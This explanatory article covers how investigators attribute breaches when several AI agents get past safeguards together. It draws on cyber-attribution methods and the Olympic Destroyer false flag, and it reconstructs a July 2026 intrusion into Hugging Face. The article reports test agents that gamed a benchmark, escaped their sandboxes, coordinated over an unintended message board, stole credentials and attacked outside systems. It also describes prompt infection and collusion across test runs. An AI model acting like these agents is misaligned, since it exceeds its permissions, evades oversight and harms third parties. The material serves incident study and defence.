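# Attributing a breach when several AI agents bypass safeguards together

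## What a joint bypass is and what an attribution must answer

An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that can use tools and act. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes what happened and plans again. Many agents can run on the same model at once, each with its own task and its own context (the text it works from). Two instances of one model therefore count as two agents, even though they share any habits and blind spots the model acquired in training.

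A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful actions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters that look for misuse. Monitors, often AI models, read what agents do and raise an alarm. Testers confine risky agents to isolated environments. Two parties matter in almost every case. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agents and holds the account they run on, and the provider is the company that hosts the model and keeps logs of the calls to it. A hospital that runs scheduling agents on a commercial model is an operator, and the company that sells it access to the model is the provider. One company can be both, as OpenAI was when its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

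A joint bypass occurs when the combined actions of two or more agents defeat a safeguard, whether or not anyone planned it. This can happen because many safeguards assess one thing at a time, such as a request, one agent's behaviour, or a model before its release. Reid and colleagues stress that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, since some failures arise only when the agents interact.

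An attribution is a finding, supported by evidence, about who or what produced an attack. Attributing an attack by a single agent is largely a matter of keeping good records, but when several agents are involved, the relevant information is scattered across their separate contexts, and an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain of events.

### Three forms of joint bypass

An operator can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and give them to different agents. A hacking group did this with Anthropic's model Claude in 2025, and according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), each part looked legitimate on its own. In this case, a human made the plan. An investigator who reads only one agent's work may find nothing wrong with it.

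Agents can also combine different abilities or access. Suppose one office agent can read salary files but cannot send email, while another can send email but cannot read the files. Neither can leak a salary alone, but if the first copies a figure into a shared document and the second quotes that document in a newsletter, the salary leaks. A person might have arranged this, or it might have happened by accident because of how permissions were divided.

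In the remaining form, agents that should work separately start to coordinate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. During cybersecurity tests, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion also coordinated through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose. The operator's instructions may not reveal this kind of coordination, so the evidence has to come from the traffic between the agents.

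Real incidents can mix these forms. Agents may start coordinating because one of them has found something the others lack, and an operator who splits up a task may choose agents for their differing access. The distinction still helps an investigator decide where to look for a plan, if there was one.

### Four questions

A complete attribution answers four questions:

1. Which operator ran the agents?
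2. Which model or models did they run on?
3. Which agents took part, and what did each of them do?
4. Which actions caused the breach, and who is responsible for it?

Different people need these answers for different reasons. A provider has to identify the operator to close an account, and a developer has to identify the model to correct a flaw. A firm has to know which of its agents were involved to stop the harm without shutting them all down. Compensation and punishment depend on the last question.

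Reid and colleagues divide this list into causal and principal attribution. Causal attribution identifies the agent that brought about an outcome. Principal attribution identifies the person or organisation, usually the operator, on whose authority the agent acted. Either can fail while the other succeeds, and they fail for different reasons.

Causal attribution fails when the record has gaps, when the decisive step is hard to identify even in a complete record, or when no decisive step exists. Many individually reasonable actions may add up to a harm, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. An investigator can then attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together, and better record-keeping does not change that. Principal attribution fails for more mundane reasons: several parties share one set of credentials, an agent serves several people and nobody logs whose task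 it was doing, or the organisation never tied its agents' identities to an accountable owner. Reid and colleagues judge that existing technology can close these gaps, at least where one organisation governs all the agents.

Suppose a clinic pays a contractor to run six agents for its office work. A filter stops any agent that can open patient records from sending files outside the clinic. One morning, a list of patients appears on the clinic's public website. The website's log shows the contractor's account, so the investigator identifies the operator within an hour. The account covers two models, but the provider's logs show that the relevant calls went to the larger one. Four agents were running on that model that morning, all with the same credentials.

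The agents' transcripts, which are step-by-step records of their reasoning and actions, show how their roles differed. The reminder agent requested a list of patients. The records agent compiled it and saved it to a shared folder. The website agent published the folder's contents, as it did every morning. The scheduling agent saw the request and did nothing.

The investigator now knows who ran the agents, which model they ran on and what each one did, but not who is to blame. The reminder agent may have misread its task or followed an instruction that a stranger had hidden in an email. The contractor may have connected the website agent to a folder it should never have had access to, or the clinic may have bought a filter that covered only one exit. If the investigator had found the hidden instruction first, the cause would be clear, but they would still not know who wrote the email.

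Even a full account of the events may not settle who is responsible. Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, found that responsibility in current agent systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable. They ask whether it should lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent, but do not answer the question. They add that responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers once agents trigger one another.

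### The parts an agent can play

Saying that an agent "took part" in a joint bypass is vague because the phrase could describe any of five roles. An initiator takes the action or makes the proposal that starts the joint effort. A knowing participant joins in while its context contains the information that the combined action will get past a safeguard. An unknowing contributor supplies a step the breach needs but lacks that information. A hijacked agent follows instructions that someone planted in material it reads, against its operator's wishes. A bystander is present but contributes nothing, though it may run on the same account and the same model as the agents that did.

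Reid and colleagues use terms such as "planning" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour, and they disclaim any suggestion that agents have human-like understanding or intent. "Knowing" can be used in the same way, to mean that the information was in the agent's context and the agent's reasoning or actions made use of it. If the website agent's transcript mentions the filter and the names on the list, that is good evidence of a knowing participant. If the transcript mentions neither, the agent was probably an unknowing contributor, but the investigator should be less confident in that finding because a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on.

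It is harder to distinguish an unknowing contributor from a hijacked agent. Reid and colleagues describe a mechanism that produces each. In the "confused deputy" problem, an agent that lacks a permission makes a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent contributes unknowingly because it treats the request as legitimate. Language models are prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. In "prompt infection", malicious instructions copy themselves from agent to agent inside ordinary messages, and a compromised agent may reword them before passing them on. Every agent along the way is hijacked, and each looks like the initiator to the agent after it. The earliest agent in the surviving logs may not be the initiator either, because the logs of earlier agents may be missing.

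An agent's role can also change during a bypass. A contributor that learns halfway through what its work is for, and carries on, becomes a knowing participant. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by Anderson's account, agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already attacking. These agents joined an attack that others had begun, and an inquiry that treats them all as initiators will misjudge how the behaviour spread.

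Mistakes about these parts put the blame on the wrong agent, usually the one closest to the visible damage. In the clinic, that is the website agent, which published the list as part of its routine work and is named in the log. If the contractor shuts it down, the fault in the reminder agent remains, and the next list may leave by another route. If a hidden email had hijacked the reminder agent and the investigator takes that agent for the initiator, the inquiry ends at the contractor and never reaches the person who wrote the email. The scheduling agent shared its credentials and its model with the others, so a finding about the account alone would implicate it too. An investigator may also make the opposite mistake and excuse a knowing participant because its own step looked harmless, even though every step looks harmless when a task has been split up well.

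### How researchers came to state the problem

Early work focused on whether combinations of models were dangerous and hardly addressed how to investigate them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed experimentally in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe alone. They concluded that developers should extend their safety testing beyond single models.

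Building on that result, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a "heterogeneous attack" as one in which several agents overcome safeguards by combining different affordances, meaning the things each is able or allowed to do. A swarm attack instead relies on large numbers, as when thousands of machines flood a website with traffic. Agents in a heterogeneous attack can differ in the tasks they specialise in, the systems and information they can reach, the safeguards they lack, or their location. The definition fits agents that pool their access better than it fits near-identical agents that begin to coordinate. The paper's category of collusion, or unwanted cooperation, is a closer match for the latter.

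Hammond and colleagues then connect heterogeneous attacks to attribution. They argue in a single sentence that responsibility for a breach is inherently difficult to attribute in a diffuse and varied network of agents, and that this slows both defence and recovery. They cite Skopik and Pahi, whose 2020 method attributes cyberattacks from technical traces. They also cite this work for a related danger, that weak authentication makes it easier to stage a false flag, a trace that an attacker plants to make the attack look like someone else's. An experiment supports the claim that combinations can defeat safeguards. Hammond and colleagues reasonably carried over the difficulty of attribution from conventional cyberattacks, where it is a known problem, but they did not test how much harder agents make it.

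*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) has a section on threat attribution that considers whether "credit assignment" methods could divide blame for an attack. Machine-learning researchers use these methods to divide a team's success among its members. Some compare the actual result with an estimate of what would have happened had one agent acted differently. Another, the Shapley value from game theory, averages how much a member adds to the possible groupings of the others. The same arithmetic could in principle divide blame, but it assumes that the agents share a goal and that the investigator knows the score they were trying to raise. In an attack, both assumptions often fail. A dishonest agent can also disguise its contribution through deceptive messages or a change of strategy, which makes these calculations unreliable.

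Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that the fault may not lie with any agent. Compromised software or unsafe system design, such as the clinic's badly placed folder, can produce the same breach. An investigator who considers only the agents may label a benign one as malicious.

Investigators commonly want to know early on whether an attack came from someone with legitimate access or from a stranger. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that in a large population of agents, it can be "normatively ambiguous" which agents are insiders and which groupings of agents deserve scrutiny. The parties may have no agreed rule for sorting the agents even when they have all the facts. The contractor's agents work inside the clinic every day on an account that the clinic does not control. A hijacked agent has an insider's credentials but acts for an outsider. Reid and colleagues warn that when a customer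 sends a personal agent to deal with a company's service agent, the company can wrongly assume that it governs every agent in the system.

The records an investigator can obtain depend on where the agents operate. If they all operate inside one organisation, the investigator can in principle obtain every log. If they operate across several organisations, each organisation's logs and identity records cover only its own systems unless the organisations have agreed to combine them. On the open internet, no authority can issue identities to all agents, and an agent that has done harm can return under a new identity.

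## Reading technical traces and spotting planted ones

Investigators rarely start with the attacker's own records, so they try to identify the attacker from traces the victim has, which security researchers call artifacts. These include server logs, leftover files, the addresses that contacted the victim's machines and sometimes malware. Some attackers plant artifacts that point to somebody else.

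Skopik and Pahi's *Under false flag* (2020) covers which artifacts help to identify an attacker and how far an investigator can trust each one. They had in mind organised groups of people, often working for a state, where a wrong attribution could lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country. They draw on an earlier survey, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016), which raises the possibility that some attackers want this to happen.

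### From traces to a named actor

The method builds on the Cyber Attribution Model, which Pahi and Skopik designed for national cybersecurity centres (*Cyber Attribution 2.0*, 2019). Earlier work often mixed the analysis of an attack with the profiling of attackers, but this model separates the two. In one part of the inquiry, analysts start from the victim and establish what happened, how, and why this victim was a target. In the other, they maintain profiles of known groups' infrastructure, capabilities and aims, based on past attacks. They then compare the results and attribute the attack to the group whose profile fits.

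If no profile fits, the analysts consider a false flag. The model includes technical false flags, which are manipulated digital evidence, and socio-political ones, which work through public claims and fake news. Pahi and Skopik note that a false flag may be meant to sway public opinion, even if it deceives no intelligence service.

The 2020 paper supplies the technical evidence for this model. Investigators identify the available data sources, gather artifacts, derive information from them and assess how trustworthy it is. They then use it to answer questions about the attacker's infrastructure, capabilities and motives before looking for a matching profile.

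Skopik and Pahi look for the artifacts using the "cyber kill chain", a standard division of an attack into seven phases. During reconnaissance, network logs may record scanning, and a run of visits to employees' social media profiles may show that someone was studying the staff. Preparing the attack leaves fewer traces, but the malware shows whether the attackers used known tools or wrote something new, which gives an idea of their resources. The delivery phase leaves emails, whose language and inside knowledge can provide clues about the attackers.

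Once the malware runs, analysts can examine its coding style, its build settings and any user names left in file paths. Command histories from the next phase show which tools the attackers used and in what order, and the timing of their actions may indicate how many people were involved and what hours they worked. In the command-and-control phase, the malware communicates with servers the attackers run. These are expensive to set up, so groups often reuse them, which can link one attack to another. The final phase shows where stolen data went and what the attackers were after.

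Skopik and Pahi add sources outside the technical systems: darknet markets, social networks, news reports and threat intelligence feeds, which are shared collections of data on known attackers. These mainly help investigators assess an attacker's motive and capability. For instance, an attack that follows a political dispute suggests who might have wanted it.

### How easily an attacker can fake each artifact

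Skopik and Pahi define an artifact's trustworthiness by how hard it is to forge. To measure this, they surveyed fifteen security experts from a forensics course in late 2019. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see the group's scores and may then revise their own. The experts considered five known hacking campaigns. For each of nine classes of information, they judged how much effort and special knowledge a forgery would take, how hard it would be to detect, how distinctive the trace was and how closely it was tied to other traces.

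Experts scored each artifact from 1 (easy to fake) to 5 (hard to fake) and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The final score is the average weighted by certainty: Σ(certainty × score) / Σ(certainty). If one expert scores an artifact 5 with a certainty of 1, and another scores it 2 with a certainty of 5, the final score is 2.5, whereas a plain average would be 3.5.

| Artifact | Question it helps to answer | Ease of faking |
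|---|---|---|
| Outside infrastructure: control servers, cloud services, domain registrations | Who acquired and paid for the servers, and did earlier attacks use them? | Hard (two classes, 4.6 and 4.4) |
| Working methods: choice and order of techniques, division of labour | How does the group operate, and does it match a known one? | Hard (4.2) |
| Malware and tools | What skills and resources did the attackers have, and who has access to these tools? | Moderate, since groups buy, rent and copy tools |
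| Internet addresses in logs | Where did the connections come from? | Easy, through intermediary servers |
| Language settings and hints in code | What language and set-up did the programmer use? | Easy |
| Online identities and claims of responsibility | Who does the attacker appear to be? | Easy, through impersonation or stolen accounts |
| Darknet traces | Did the attackers buy tools or services? | Very easy |
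| Events in the real world | Who had a motive, and why now? | Disputed among the experts |

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about these results. It describes working methods as the highest-scoring class, although outside infrastructure scored higher. One passage says the experts disagreed most about real-world events, while another says they disagreed most about online identities. More seriously, the scores are opinions from a small group, and the survey did not test whether investigators could detect actual forgeries.

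One part of the ranking, however, has a clear explanation. Traces outside the victim's network are harder to fake because someone has to register the domain and rent the server, and other companies keep records of both. But these records are hard to get. Skopik and Pahi point out that often only a state, if anyone, can obtain the history of which domain names were linked to which addresses.

They apply the method to the April 2015 attack on TV5Monde, a French television network. Screens went black for hours, and messages supporting Islamic State appeared on its social media accounts under the name CyberCaliphate. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an analyst describes this kind of ruse, in which a state actor invents a group of activist hackers and uses it to claim an attack. The CyberCaliphate claim rested on hijacked accounts and a website, which are both weak evidence.

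Other traces suggested a different attacker. The attackers had first entered the network in January and spent weeks studying it. They used malware linked to APT28, a Russian hacking group, and the CyberCaliphate website was on a block of internet addresses that APT28 had also used. Skopik and Pahi consider three explanations: two unrelated intrusions, APT28 passing information to somebody else, or APT28 posing as Islamists. The high-scoring artifacts favour the last explanation. Skopik and Pahi treat this as confirmation of their survey, but Western intelligence services already blamed Russia, so the case illustrates their method but is a weak test of it.

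The case also illustrates their main reason for optimism. They argue that an attacker can forge most artifacts individually, but will struggle to get every detail right because modern computer systems are so complex. Investigators should therefore check whether the whole story is consistent. If a false flag requires ten independent details and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 35%.

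### The Olympic Destroyer case

On 9 February 2018, malware hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony. The Wi-Fi failed, and the Olympic website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, spread between machines using stolen passwords and carried a "wiper", a component that destroys files.

Within days, analysts had several suspects. Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, reviewed the evidence for each. A file name and a method of wiping files resembled those of the Lazarus Group, which researchers associate with North Korea. The security company Intezer found that 18.5% of the malware's code also appeared in a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on a program anyone can download. The malware also spread much as NotPetya did, which caused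 enormous damage in 2017.

The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a hidden record, called a Rich header, of which tools produced them and how many parts each one contributed. This record can serve as a fingerprint of a programmer's set-up. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reports that the wiper's header exactly matched that of a known Lazarus program and matched no other file Kaspersky's analysts knew of.

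Some of the analysts were sceptical because other habits did not fit Lazarus. The group protected its malware with passwords of thirty or more characters, while the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". The analysts compared the header with the program that contained it. According to a companion post on Securelist, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus program.

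A second version of the wiper supported this conclusion. It was time-stamped more than an hour after the attack on the hotels near the Games, and its header was genuine. The analysts inferred that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake header.

Kaspersky could now say that someone had tried to frame Lazarus, but not who. The attackers had rented the kinds of servers and privacy services that APT28 had used before, but the analysts recognised that this might be another attempt to frame someone. Talos also declined to name a culprit, calling the evidence contradictory and questioning whether anyone should attribute an attack based on software alone.

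In October 2020, the US and UK governments blamed the attack on Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of six members of the unit. In the indictment, the department alleges that the group studied Lazarus malware in the months before the attack in order to imitate it, and that one officer created email accounts for a related campaign using infrastructure that the group used for Olympic Destroyer. An indictment is only an accusation, but the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) names the same unit and puts the probability that it was responsible at 95% or more. The UK also found that the unit had tried to pass as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

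Both governments hold the same unit responsible for NotPetya. One resemblance that analysts noticed in the first week had therefore pointed to the right group, but they could not distinguish it from the planted ones by examining the malware alone.

### How much protection complexity gives

Olympic Destroyer supports the claim that a false flag is hard to keep consistent. The attackers copied the header perfectly, but the deception failed because the header did not match the code around it. The case also shows how much an investigator needs to benefit from such mistakes. Kaspersky's analysts had administrative access to an affected hotel server, the hotel's network records and a large collection of malware for comparison. They also happened to find the version without the fake header.

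Exposing the false flag did not identify the attacker. The public accusation came 32 months after the attack. It included claims about the officers' research and their use of a server in Moscow, which a malware sample could not have revealed. Talos had warned in 2018 that organisations with intelligence sources might know more and be reluctant to share it.

Skopik and Pahi's argument applies best to an attacker who wants investigators to believe one story, because an attacker who only wants to confuse them does not need the clues to agree. The clues in Olympic Destroyer pointed to several different culprits, and the contradictions kept analysts occupied.

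Inconsistencies also arise without deception. Skopik and Pahi list several ways attackers can leave misleading traces unintentionally: they reuse published code, buy malware, rent an attack as a service or take over a stranger's server. An odd detail therefore justifies a closer look but does not prove that anyone planted it. The known false flags are also a biased sample, because one that worked would be recorded as a correct attribution.

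The chance of forgery limits how much a match can prove, however exact it is. The weight of a trace depends on how likely it would be if the suspect were responsible, divided by how likely it would be if someone else were. Suppose, for illustration, that a header would match by accident once in 10,000 cases. A match could then multiply the odds that the suspect was responsible by up to 10,000. But if one in fifty other attackers would copy the header deliberately, the multiplier falls to about 50.

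### The same artifacts in an attack by AI agents

AI agents leave many of the same artifacts as human attackers, but some of these artifacts are much less informative when an agent leaves them. It helps to ask whether the attack needed a trace to work. The wiper would have run without the fake header, but the attack needed the stolen passwords. Olympic Destroyer added each password it collected to the next copy of itself, so Kaspersky's analysts could compare copies and trace the outbreak back to at least three starting points. They still had to discard some copies, because other researchers had run the worm on test machines and uploaded the results.

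Language loses most of its value as evidence when AI agents write the text. Spelling mistakes and unusual phrasing may reveal a person's native language, but a language model can write fluent emails and code comments in whatever language the operator chooses. The operator's own instructions to the agents would be better evidence, if an investigator can recover them.

Working hours also become less useful as evidence, because agents can work around the clock. They were ambiguous even at Pyeongchang, where the attackers were active mostly outside Korean office hours. Securelist suggested that the attackers might have been avoiding attention or living in another time zone. An investigator may still learn something from when a person had to step in, for instance to start the agents or approve an action.

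The order of events can still help show how an agent got a piece of information. If one agent writes a password to a shared file at 10:02 and another uses it at 10:03, the first may have supplied it. If the second was already using the password at 10:01, it must have got it some other way. As long as the clocks are accurate, this reasoning holds whether a person or an agent took each action.

Behaviour is harder to interpret when AI agents carry out the attack. Skopik and Pahi use differences in behaviour to estimate how many people took part and how they divided the work. Instances of the same model behave similarly, so fifty agents may look like one attacker. An operator who uses several models may look like several groups.

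Skill is also a weaker clue than it was. Skopik and Pahi consider a high level of professionalism hard to fake and carelessness easy to fake, but an operator can now get much of that professionalism by paying for a capable model. In their survey they asked, among other things, how much labour and special knowledge a forgery would require, and agents reduce both. The score of 4.2 for working methods is therefore probably too high for attacks by agents. The argument from consistency is also weaker, because agents can help write a cover story and check it for contradictions.

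Credentials, accounts and hosts (the machines on which programs run) are more reliable evidence. Agents need somewhere to run, a way into the target, and usually an account with a provider, whose logs may identify the operator. The more agents take part, the more an investigator has to rely on matching these traces with one another. The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 700 agents.

A credential trace shows which login was used, but not who used it. According to the US Department of Justice, the Olympic hackers spent four weeks using the login of a database developer who worked for one of the victims. Agents can also share credentials or, as in the Mythos 5 tests, use accounts that other agents created, so the name on an account may not show which agent was using it.

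### Identifying the model

Code written by a model shows the model's habits instead of the programmer's, so it offers a clue to which model was used but less evidence of who used it. Two studies from 2025 trained classifiers, programs that sort samples into categories, to recognise which model had written a piece of code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) used C programs, and *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi and Cherif, 2025) used 50,000 JavaScript programs from twenty models.

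| Study | Models to choose from | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* | Two from the same family | up to 97.56% | 2.4% |
| *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* | Several | up to 95.40% | 4.6% |
| Tihanyi and Cherif | Five | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Tihanyi and Cherif | Ten | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| Tihanyi and Cherif | Twenty | 88.5% | 11.5% |

These results are strong, since guessing among twenty models would be right only 5% of the time. Tihanyi and Cherif also found that their method still worked after they removed comments and heavily transformed the code, which suggests the signature lies in a program's structure as well as its surface.

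An investigator with several files can, in principle, do better than these figures suggest. If the classifier is right 88.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will correctly identify at least three out of five files about 99% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because files from one attack often come from similar instructions, and whatever misleads the classifier about one file may mislead it about all of them.

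The error rate more than doubles between ten models and twenty, and a real investigation may involve far more than twenty. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will also give a wrong answer if the real model is not on it. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that identifying individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, and proposes identifying families of related models instead. Knowing the family may be enough to narrow a search, but not to correct a flaw in one particular model.

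Asking a suspected model whether it wrote the code may not reveal much. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested this on commercial models without special training and found balanced accuracy between 49% and 58%, where chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's success rate on its own code and its success rate on other code, so a model gains nothing by always answering yes.

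When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their accuracy closely tracked how often their own solution was the longer one. The correlation was 0.93 across fourteen pairings, which suggests that length accounts for about 86% of the variation. When the models had to say which of two solutions a named model had written, they did well on some pairs and consistently chose the wrong one on others. Code can evidently contain a signature that a trained classifier detects and the model itself does not, so an investigator should not treat a model's confession or denial as evidence.

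The same experiment is also relevant to unplanned cooperation between agents. Barkhordar and Thapa point out that instances of one model might collude instead of monitoring each other if they recognised each other's code. Their results suggest that instances are unlikely to recognise each other by code style alone, though agents could still identify each other through messages or names.

An agent's behaviour may identify its model even when it leaves no code behind. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes how a website can infer the model behind a browser agent from its actions on the page, without alerting the agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines the timing of an agent's traffic with its network connections and its behaviour in the browser. Some of these features come from the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) sets out to identify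 both the model and the harness behind an attack. A customised harness can be the more useful clue, because fewer people will use the same one.

Even perfect identification of the model leaves many suspects. If twenty models each have 1,000 operators who could have carried out an attack, identifying the model reduces the number of suspects from 20,000 to 1,000. It also doesn't distinguish between agents that run on the same model.

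### Where the method stops

Skopik and Pahi designed their method to name a human group or a state. They note that the aim is usually to identify the group, because its members change and are hard to identify individually. If a military unit carries out an attack, its government is responsible, whichever officer wrote the code. The method therefore has no step for dividing an act among the participants.

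In the clinic from the previous section, artifacts that identify credentials and models would quickly lead an investigator to the contractor and the model. But the four agents shared credentials and a model, so those artifacts cannot show what each agent did, or whether the leak would have happened without the website agent. To establish that, the investigator needs the agents' transcripts and a way to test causes.

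Profiles are also harder to use with agents. A profile describes a group's past attacks, but an agent may exist for only an afternoon and have no earlier attacks to compare. Its operator may have a history, but that will help little if the agents did something the operator never intended.

Under the Cyber Attribution Model, analysts should consider a false flag when the evidence shows great skill but the only available suspect has no motive. This rule makes sense if a human planned every attack. After an unplanned joint bypass, however, the mismatch between skill and motive may be genuine, and an investigator who follows the rule could spend weeks looking for an outsider who does not exist.

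## A full investigation: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and copied private data and source code. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated environments without open access to the internet.

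Some of these tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve their task looked for another way to get a passing score. They discovered that Artifactory, which OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages, also let them leave messages for each other and reach the internet. The messages grew into a shared board, and the attack on Hugging Face began as one project on that board.

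*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with records that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their text. It published its own technical report on the same day as theirs.

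| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start the main message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over an outside party's computing environment and use it as a base |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents obtain internal Hugging Face data, then run commands on its servers |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at once, including the main coordinators |
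| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without naming an operator |
| 20 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their findings |
| 25 September | Outside researchers publish evidence they found on the public internet |

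### Finding the operator

At first, Hugging Face had only its own evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose refusals somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

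The route of the attack also pointed away from OpenAI. The agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that someone was renting from the cloud company Modal, and they attacked Hugging Face from there. An investigator who traced the connections back would have reached Modal and then its customer, who was another victim.

But Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while it was shutting the intruders out. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face built from these logs, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face checked these actions against its own server logs.

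On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They had no reason yet to connect the activity with Hugging Face, and OpenAI still regards it as separate from the attack.

The inquiry led to an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and passed on a warning. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. Two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the network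 name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

Each of these traces would have been weak evidence on its own. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The login for the storage account had also leaked before the agents used it, and a network name is easy to copy. But all three were unlikely to turn up by coincidence in the private records of two companies. OpenAI's logs then showed its agents carrying out the attack. Someone trying to frame OpenAI would have had to plant evidence in those logs too, and OpenAI had good reason to look for signs of that before it accepted the blame.

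OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic a week later, and OpenAI rebuilt it, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. An operator may therefore hold the decisive evidence about itself for weeks before anyone recognises it.

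Hugging Face also had to correct what it had written about other parties. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the correction to 30 July. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and their infrastructure was not involved. The sandbox at Modal carried the name of a related benchmark, CyberGym, but an unknown third party had set it up, with an entry point that the official version lacks. Modal said that its platform had not been compromised. A software name usually identifies the original authors, who may have nothing to do with the copy an attacker uses.

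### Identifying the models

The operator's records showed which models the agents ran on, so nobody had to infer this from the style of the agents' code. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. They could not rule out that a small amount of activity came from other models.

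OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it trained the model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. This training may help explain what happened, but the difference between the two models is hard to measure from the published figures. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the main board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. If there were 700 attackers, with an estimated 95% from the research model and 5% from Sol, then about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. This is a rough calculation, and the agents also differed in when they started and how long they could run.

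Sol's share was small, but its agents took an active part in the intrusion. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent reproduced an attack that the research model's agents had developed, and it ran code on another Hugging Face server. Another Sol agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Correcting only the research model would leave Sol's behaviour unexamined.

On 19 July, agents running a third model recovered keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI treats this as part of a separate episode that targeted its own infrastructure. An investigator who grouped actions by credential could easily have merged the two episodes and wrongly concluded that the third model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

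### From one agent to seven hundred

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentioned a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes, but its technical timeline still described the intruder as "the agent". This was a natural reading from the victim's side because the agents used a common base, exchanged credentials and tools, and mostly ran on one model.

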